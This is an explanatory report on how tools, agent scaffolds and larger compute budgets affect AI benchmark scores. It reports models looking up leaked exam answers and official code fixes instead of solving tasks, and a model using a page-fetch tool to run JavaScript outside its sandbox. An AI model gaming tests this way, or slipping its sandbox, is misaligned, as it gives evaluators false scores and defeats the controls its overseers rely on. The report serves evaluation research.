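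On AIME 2025, a US high-school mathematics competition, code execution raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 87% to 100% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95% to 100%, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can sometimes find the answer by brute force.

ArXivMath tests research mathematics with questions taken from the abstracts of new papers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. The test has 49 problems, each run four times, so the difference is five correct answers out of 196, which could be luck. Anthropic doesn't specify the tools. If they included web search, the model could have found the answers in the public abstracts.

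### Finding the answer instead of working it out

A model with search can answer an exam question by finding the research paper behind it, as a good researcher would. But if it finds a page that reproduces the question with its answer, its score no longer measures research ability. Search engines have indexed copies of Humanity's Last Exam, along with blogs and papers that discuss its questions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that this may inflate the scores of agents that don't filter their searches.

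Developers use different filters to keep models from finding exam answers online. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reports that Meta blocked four websites in the run where Muse Spark 1.1 scored 62.1%. Anthropic blocks a longer list of sources in both the search and fetch tools. A second model then checks every transcript for signs that Fable 5.1 got an answer from a page about the exam, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases wrong.

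The transcript review catches cheating that the blocklist misses. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating among the 2,500 questions. Such a small correction suggests that leakage doesn't account for much of Anthropic's reported gains. It isn't evidence about developers that filter less, and no detector can find cheating that leaves no trace in the transcript.

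Anthropic also had to restrict the fetch tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in search results. In internal tests, a model that could fetch any address was able to send its own JavaScript through public web services, which ran the code outside the sandbox and could make any web request. The tool was meant for reading pages, but it gave the model a second, unrestricted way to run code. A list of the tools in an evaluation may therefore understate what the model could do with them.

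### The part of the gain that comes from training

These gains require no change to a model's weights, but developers prepared models for them during training. Toolformer and WebGPT learned only to use tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly train general models to plan and recover from errors as well. A paired score therefore measures how much tools help a model that has already practiced with similar ones. The same search engine might help a model without that practice much less, and an unfamiliar laboratory program might at first give any model little help.

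Making fewer tool calls is also a sign of skill. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave every model the same code execution and image inspection tools for 161 questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. More intelligent models tended to make fewer calls, and models often answered wrongly after inspecting an image at length. The test had no run without tools, so it can't show how much the tools raised scores, but it does show that the number of tool calls is a poor measure of whether a model got their full benefit.

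### The design of the tool

Tools that give a model the same access can help it more or less depending on how they take requests and present results. In the SymPy example, one search tool might return every line in the library that contains "kern", with no file names, while another might return a short list of files with the number of matches in each. The longer output fills the prompt with text the model doesn't need. A poor enough tool could be worse than none, because it uses up the budget and distracts the model.

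The SWE-agent project tested this idea on real software bugs by redesigning the commands a model uses to view, search and edit code. Guo and colleagues credit it as the first to show empirically that such a redesign can substantially raise SWE-bench scores without changing the underlying model. This is better evidence about interfaces than the paired scores above, because the model could access the code under either design.

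The interface also includes what the software passes back to the model between calls. Kimi trained K3 with all its earlier thinking kept in the prompt, and warns that the quality of K3's output may become highly unstable if a scaffold leaves that thinking out. An evaluator who runs K3 in a standard scaffold that discards earlier thinking could record a low score and wrongly attribute it to the model.

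### Tasks that a tool makes possible

Average gains hide the cases where a tool matters most. Many tasks are chains in which every step must succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances for each step:

p = p(find the data) × p(process it correctly) × p(present it correctly)

Suppose a model would process the data for a task correctly 60% of the time and present it correctly 90% of the time, but can't get the data. Its success rate is zero. A database tool that works 95% of the time raises the rate to 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 51%, without changing the model's other abilities. A much weaker model would also score zero without the tool, so a test without the tool couldn't show the difference between them.

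Tools can remove one obstacle to a task and leave others in place, as tests of plasmid design show. Plasmids are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, and designing one means finding the right DNA sequences, joining them in the right order and saving the result in the correct format. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests in which models had web search and bioinformatics software. In an easy version, the testers supplied the database keys for the sequences, while in a hard version the model had to work out which sequences it needed and where to find them. Models learned to do even the hard retrieval, which is nearly impossible from memory because a single wrong letter can ruin a sequence. They still struggled to design a whole plasmid, partly because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

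A score of zero in a test without tools is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task, especially when ordinary software can perform the missing step. An evaluator can learn more by supplying the output of that step by hand, as the Institute did with the database keys, and checking whether the model can finish the task. If it can, the model will be able to do the whole task once someone connects the tool.

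## Agent scaffolds with the model held fixed

The scaffold that passes requests and results between a model and its tools also affects the score. Researchers who kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold have reported differences from less than one percentage point to nearly 48. Much of that variation depends on how good the weaker scaffold was, and some is chance.

### The parts of a scaffold

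A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so all it has to go on is the text that the scaffold sends it. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a scaffold by three procedures. C builds the text, U carries out the model's reply and records what happened, and T determines when to stop. If s is the state of the task (the history so far, the files, any plan and the remaining budget), one turn of the loop is

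context = C(s)

action = a reply drawn from the model, given the context

(result, new s) = U(s, action)

The loop repeats until T signals a stop. The model's weights affect only the middle line, unless C or U makes extra calls to the model, for instance to write a summary.

In a plain ReAct loop, C sends the whole history, U runs the requested command, and T stops the run when the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. Most scaffolds in daily use add to this loop.

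In a planning step, the model lists the stages of the job before it acts. The scaffold can then show the list on every turn, so that forty steps into a repair the model still has a reminder to run the tests. A plan can also do harm if the model writes it before seeing the relevant files and then sticks to it.

An agent's history grows at every step until it no longer fits in the context window, the most text a model can read at once. Scaffolds handle this through context management. One method is compaction, which summarizes the history but may drop a detail that matters later. Another is to keep notes in files. The popular minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent does neither, so a run ends when it fills the window.

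Subagents, or helper agents, are additional model calls that have their own history and a narrower task, such as finding every function that calls `kernS`. Only their answers go into the main history, so it stays short.

Checking can mean running tests, having another copy of the model rate the work, or applying a fixed rule. For example, OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, ends a run if the model keeps repeating the same failing action.

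Real scaffolds mix these parts. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven relied mainly on a ReAct loop, but 11 combined more than one kind of loop. Some retried whole attempts, and some searched a tree of possible patches. One gave the model no tools to call, and another offered 37 kinds of action. Two finished scaffolds therefore differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely shows which differences mattered.

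### One bug in two scaffolds

Scaffolds can structure the repair of the SymPy bug very differently. In a ReAct loop, the model works without outside review in one continuous record of searches, edits and trial runs, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last.

A planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the same model three roles, each with its own prompt. The planner splits the job into reproducing the crash, finding where kernS reads the missing variable, fixing the bug and running the tests. The actor uses the tools to carry out these sub-tasks. The rater reviews the progress and accepts it or requests a revision.

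The first patch might stop the crash but make kernS return a wrong result for some other formula. In the ReAct loop, the model notices this only if it decides to run more tests. In the other design, the rater has a fixed opportunity to ask for them. But the rater has the same weights as the actor and may share its misunderstanding, and the planner had to divide up the work before any role had read the code. For a one-line repair, the extra roles may raise the cost without improving the result.

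### METR's baseline from 2024

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2024. It wanted to measure how much a modest outside effort could improve a finished model's performance, which affects how large a safety margin evaluators should leave. The test used 195 tasks that METR expected to be moderately easy for agents of the time, such as fixing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering GAIA questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

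METR first measured how much GPT-4 improved from the training OpenAI gave it after it had learned to predict text. In the same simple scaffold, the model without this training solved 5% of tasks, and the version released in June 2023 solved 30%. The gain isn't a scaffold effect, because the training changed the weights, but it gives a sense of scale. It was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

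METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold around it. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, rewrote prompts, and added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. Its last change was to have the agent generate eight possible actions at every turn and take the one that a reward model rated highest. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of error of 6 points. The increase was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, but this range is rough because both scores came from the same tasks.

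The 8-point gain includes any contribution from the reward model, which METR made by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The model that proposed the actions kept its weights, but the agent included a second set of weights that OpenAI had not released. The agent also used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps. If the reward model helped at all, prompts and tools alone added less than 8 points.

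METR also adapted two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple agent with the same model. The ReAct version did very poorly until METR added code that shortened long outputs and cut off commands that never finished. A researcher who used the unmodified version as a baseline could have reported a large gain from adding a time limit.

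METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act on instructions. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It had tried only some of the obvious techniques, and its tasks did not test dangerous skills, for which developers may have optimized their models less.

### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

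By 2026, developers had put far more work into scaffolds than METR had in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have elaborate prompts and to-do lists, and each company has tuned its product for its own models. Readers of METR's results therefore asked whether its plainer scaffolds were causing it to underestimate those models.

In February 2026, METR compared agent scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that a model completes about half the time. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe, METR's own scaffold, makes several model calls before each action. One call gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

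Neither commercial product, Claude Code or Codex, did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times (a bootstrap) and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

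METR checked several ways the comparison could have been unfair. It read transcripts where a commercial scaffold had done much worse and found that the grader had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks. It rescored those answers. It also gave Claude Code four times the original budget of 8 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. Some handicaps remained. Claude Code and Codex are both designed to work with a person at the keyboard, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help when no user was present. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may work better in that scaffold.

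The result supports using a simple, well-maintained scaffold as a baseline. It covers two models and compares scaffolds that all worked well, so it doesn't show that a badly chosen scaffold would do as well.

### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports larger differences. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. The study ran five models in a ReAct loop, a planner-actor-rater scaffold, and a planner-executor scaffold, where the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. With each scaffold, each model made three attempts at 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next level.

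The main measure is the gap, in percentage points, between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. Many attempts with Claude models crashed because of a software fault, so the table gives two results for the harder level, one that counts those attempts as wrong and one that excludes them.

| Model | Level 1, crashes left out | Level 2, crashes counted as wrong | Level 2, crashes left out |
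|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. The gap between the best and worst of the three scaffolds did not shrink steadily as models got stronger. Gaps of a few points are weak evidence that the scaffolds differ, because noise alone would separate the best and worst of three scores by that much even if the scaffolds were identical.

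Starace reports other problems with the large gaps. The registered plan specified reasoning mode, but it was switched off for the runs to control costs. Planning and rating may partly replace the reasoning these models would normally do before answering, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct kept the benchmark's standard set, which had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and an editor. Opus gained 1.20 logits over ReAct with planner-actor-rater and 1.29 with planner-executor. These two scaffolds have quite different structures but gave nearly the same gain, and the tools they shared could explain much of it.

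The crashes affect the headline number most. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. The most common fault was an error from Anthropic's page-fetching tool that the software couldn't read, and it mainly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds. Marking those attempts wrong lowers the scaffold's score because of a software fault. Leaving them out may overstate the scaffold's performance, since attempts that ran into trouble on the web were probably harder than average. The true figure for Opus is plausibly between 14 and 28 points.

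More structure did not consistently help. On the harder questions, with crashes counted as wrong, planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct only for Haiku and Opus. On the easier questions, Haiku fell to 22.6% with planner-executor. Starace had predicted that planning ahead would help most on questions that come with documents. It did not, although there were only 16 such questions.

The agents' behavior did differ consistently. On the harder questions, the ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-executor. After a tool error, the ReAct agents reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-executor. A rater or a written plan may help an agent recover, but the gap could also come from the errors themselves, which differ between tools.

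### Cost and accuracy on a public leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the accuracy and cost of models on agent benchmarks, often with more than one scaffold. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses its data on 18 models to compare scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold.

In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of that decline. The differences between scaffolds were clearest on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Most specialist scaffolds also raised accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens.

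The effects often depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA, the Open Deep Research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A model that outranked another in the general scaffold had only about a 58% chance of also doing so in the other scaffold.

The finding that drew the most attention is that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. The researchers predicted scores, in logits, from the benchmark and the price of the run. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did.

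That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because stronger models usually cost more, so a regression that includes price attributes some of the difference between models to price. Most scaffolds in the data also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The general scaffold has the model take every action by writing Python code, which is awkward for some jobs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the general scaffold's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified next to those of SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for repairing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% of tasks in the general scaffold and 68% in SWE-agent. GPT-5 solved 12% and 46%, and o4-mini had a gap of nearly 48 points. These differences are among the largest on record,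 and they reflect how poorly the general scaffold suited code repair. Gundlach and colleagues say that their results are relative to this baseline, and that many of the alternatives would have looked very good against a baseline without tools.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among frontier models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while switching from that scaffold to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4%. But models of similar strength will always differ little in score, so this comparison favors the scaffold. Their other examples come largely from public reports, and people are more likely to publish large gains than small ones. Their proposal that anyone who reports an agent's score should also disclose the scaffold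 doesn't depend on the scaffold mattering more than the model.

### Changing the scaffold compared with running it again

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed, because the model samples its replies at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. A comparison that runs each scaffold once can't separate this variation from the effect of the scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore repeated runs without changing anything and used the results as a baseline for comparing scaffolds.

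One study ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The agents had no internet access, because in early trials with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix. One set of tasks contained the 45 hardest problems, and another contained 447 of the rest.

Rerunning the 45 hard tasks typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Most tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run were not solved by that scaffold alone in the second. A model also tended to edit the same files whichever scaffold it ran in.

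No scaffold led consistently across the seven models. On the larger set of code-repair tasks, which four of the models attempted, success rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). The results were this close even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and offers a single tool.

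Some combinations did differ by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, likely because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a long reply was cut off, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. On the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. On the larger set, those two scaffolds scored less than 2 points apart with the same model.

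For some models, costs varied more across scaffolds than scores did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks, but the three scaffolds cost nearly the same with Claude Opus 5.5.

Liu and Han also calculated how small a difference such tests can detect. With 45 tasks and one run each, a true difference of 13 points is statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a true difference of 5 points is significant about four times in five. Small tests that find almost no difference are therefore weak evidence that two scaffolds perform equally well, as are gains of a few points in a single run that they differ. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over two runs, the difference was 1.8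 points and not significant.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives similar results on 642 coding tasks. It tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds each, and the gaps between a model's best and worst scaffold were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. The two smaller gaps were for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so their scores had little room to vary. The 7.5-point gap was for Inkling, the weakest of the three.

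### Accounting and investment banking

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where developers have tuned models and scaffolds the longest. Two benchmarks of office work also show small effects.

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling a ledger with its supporting documents. They compared a plain loop with a scaffold they built with Ramp, a finance software company. The Ramp scaffold could send subagents to read files in parallel, checked tool requests before running them and blocked repeated calls. Both scaffolds had the same 91 working tools and the same token limit.

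The Ramp scaffold raised scores by an average of 1.2 points across eight models. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, the only significant change, while the other seven gained an average of 0.3. Claude Fable 5, which used subagents in 89% of its runs, scored 0.8 points lower.

An analysis of 74 failures by the three best models suggests why. None involved misuse of a tool, and reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Fable 5 found the right documents but treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission, so it released $15,000 that the company should have kept restricted. Subagents and checks on tool requests do not prevent such mistakes.

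*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on making the spreadsheets and slides that junior investment bankers produce, and grades the results against detailed checklists. Each model was run three times in each of three open-source scaffolds. Average scores per scaffold ranged from 52.9 to 53.2 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 54.5 to 56.7 for GPT-5.2. Running time differed much more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 30 minutes per task in OpenHands and 16 in OpenCode.

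Scores rose significantly when the prompt included a banker's working knowledge and formatting conventions. Written instructions can supply this information about the profession, which the agents had lacked and a general-purpose scaffold can't provide.

### How large and near-zero effects can both be right

The largest gains usually come from fixing a faulty scaffold. *Claw-SWE-bench*, which Liu and Han cite, reports that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Fixing such a fault can add 50 points, after which further refinement may add almost nothing. METR compared working scaffolds in 2026 and found no clear difference between them, though the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general scaffold was clearly a poor choice for repairing code. The measured gain therefore depends on how well the baseline scaffold already works.

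A scaffold can also work well with one model and badly with another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four general scaffolds, and also ran two of those models in their developers' own scaffolds. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands and 30% in a lean scaffold called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Each score comes from one run per task, so the 8-point difference between the two models in OpenHands could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to PI.

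The transcripts show that such differences can arise because a scaffold that catches a certain error is very useful, but only to models that make that error. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent until it runs out of time, which happened in 34 runs. GPT-6 Astra rarely needed the scaffold to set a limit because it set its own on most commands. Kimi K3 often left a required field out of its edit requests, and did best in a scaffold called openJiuwen on all three benchmarks in the study.

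Some of these matches may come from training, since a developer can train a model inside its own scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, also cited by Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. But the developer's own scaffold isn't reliably the best. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra didn't score highest in Codex on any of them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares developers' scaffolds with Inspect, a general evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its company's scaffold than in Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower in the scaffold associated with it. The differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

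Unequal budgets can make a scaffold look better than it is. An agent that proposes eight actions per turn, or hands work to subagents, gets some of its gain from extra computation that a simple loop could have used for a longer run or a second attempt. But spending more doesn't guarantee a better score. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. Unequal access to information can matter as much as unequal budgets. If one scaffold had let the Qwen agents search the web and another had not, the first could have scored higher by finding the published fixes.

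Shares of variance also need careful comparison, because researchers divide up different things. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 0.3% of the variance in single pass-or-fail outcomes to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. Most of that variance depends on the task and on chance. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on medical tasks and put the scaffold's share at about a quarter. They first averaged over all the tasks of a type, which removed the differences between tasks and much of the noise, and they counted the fit between model and scaffold as part of the scaffold's share. The two percentages could therefore differ greatly even if the scaffolds moved scores by the same number of points.

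An evaluator testing whether a model lacks a dangerous ability learns more from that model's best result than from an average over models. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the highest score to find a system's maximum capability. It also helps to count separately how often the agent finishes normally and submits something a grader can assess, as *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did for more than 52,000 runs. If many runs end abnormally, the evaluator has reason to try another scaffold before concluding anything about the model.

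In *Finding the Right Fit*, Kimi K3 failed a task to repair a payments system in OpenHands but passed it with the same design in PI and openJiuwen. In OpenHands, it worked out the complete design, then sent the same malformed edit request four times. OpenHands stopped the run before the model had written any code.

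## More computation per task: longer runs, repeated attempts and selection

The same model in the same scaffold often solves more tasks when it can use more computation. In the SymPy example, a model that runs out of tokens after one bad patch might have fixed kernS with a higher token limit or on a fresh attempt. Users choose how much computation to use on each task, so a developer that tests a model at one compute budget can't assume that they will stay within it.

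### Ways to use more computation

The simplest way to use more computation on a task is to let the model run longer, searching, editing and testing until it finishes or uses up a larger token budget. Compaction lets a run continue past the context window and total tens of millions of tokens, although the model reads only a small part of them at once.

Repeated submission lets the model revise or replace an answer after submitting it. This tends to help more if the model gets useful feedback, such as a list of failed tests.

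Parallel attempts each start from scratch with the same prompt, and random sampling makes them differ. Choosing among the results then requires running tests, taking a majority vote or asking a model to judge. Some scaffolds combine several of these methods. One of them, LATS, uses a tree search that took about 80 times the computation of a single answer.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

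1 − (1−p)^k

If each attempt at a task independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Pass@k is the share of tasks with at least one success in k attempts.

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the twenty answers is correct. Someone who can't recognize a correct answer and picks at random has only a 5% chance of being right. A majority vote may do even worse, since on average only one of the twenty answers is correct, and two matching wrong answers would outvote a single correct one.

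An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose 500 of 10,000 attempts are correct, and a check accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 500 correct answers and 475 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 51% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that the check accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, twenty attempts raise its score from 5% to 64%. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 5% after twenty attempts.

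*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from repeated attempts remains when an agent has to choose among them without knowing the final grades. Its 26 engineering tasks include designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. Agents get some test cases to work with, but the score depends on hidden ones. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. For the seven strongest, taking the attempt with the best hidden score added 14 to 18 points to the average.

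On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, choosing attempts by their results on the visible cases added 6.4 points across all the models, about half of what choosing by the hidden scores would have added. It achieved 71% of that possible gain in physical engineering and machine learning but only 34% in software, where one attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads.

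### A loop that writes, checks and rewrites proofs

A model can also check its own work during a run and use the results to improve it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop that does this for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest with six problems that require full proofs.

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigor and tells it to give partial results instead of guessing.
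2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as an examiner. It goes through the proof step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, without trying to fix them.
4. As an option, the model reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the proof, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a proof that passes the examination five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious errors.

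Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query and almost always used them all on its first draft. Step 2 helped because it was a new query, which let the model use up to 32,768 more.

Requiring a proof to pass all five examinations reduces the chance of accepting a bad proof but raises the chance of rejecting a correct one. If the examinations are independent and each misses a fatal error 20% of the time, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. If each also wrongly rejects a correct proof 10% of the time, that proof passes all five only 59% of the time. The examinations may be far from independent, however, since the same model writes and examines the proof.

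The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest (83%, although the paper gives 85.7%) with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The baseline already used repeated attempts. MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics contests, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best for human grading. The chosen solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5.

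This comparison didn't hold computation equal, because Huang and Yang repeated the whole loop to obtain correct solutions. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation rather than using it better. MathArena later ran their published code with Gemini on a contest for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, and the model alone scored 57.7%.

*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company RedNote's system earned a perfect score on the 2026 problems, up from the 35 out of 42 points that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned in 2025. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), Huawei also reported full marks, and an investor who tested four other leading systems said they all solved every problem. These systems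 have different weights, so we can't tell from their scores how much such a loop would add to a current model.

### The AI Security Institute's study of larger budgets

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study that combined longer runs, compaction and repeated submissions. It gave models token budgets roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. The study covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, but did not test every model on every benchmark.

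Six models, three from Anthropic's Opus series and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, were tested on five of the benchmarks. These were Terminal-Bench 2.0, the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 12 very hard mathematics problems from FrontierMath, the hard subset of HealthBench (medical conversations that a model grades against physicians' checklists), and Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions. Results for the other two benchmarks, which cover computer security, came from earlier Institute tests of ten models on 71 short challenges and five models on one long exercise.

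On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task in a plain ReAct-style scaffold, with up to 999 submissions per run. In five of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended once an answer was fully correct. In the other five, the model received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer. A separate model ended any run that had settled on one answer and submitted it three or more times.

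The table shows the models' average gain, in points, from the usual budget to the tested one. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last column is the combined gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Tested budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Combined gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
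|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The apparent gain on Terminal-Bench was negligible, but the tested budget was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range. The top of that range corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. Per tenfold increase in budget, Terminal-Bench gained more than Humanity's Last Exam, though a rate estimated from such a small increase is rough. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is also uncertain, because it amounts to only about 1.4 of 12 problems and the study's spread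 is ±11 points.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it. The scores without feedback therefore apply in practice only if someone can find the correct answer among the submissions. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

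Allowing more than one submission raised success by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Programmers can often get this kind of feedback from tests, but someone with a new research question usually can't.

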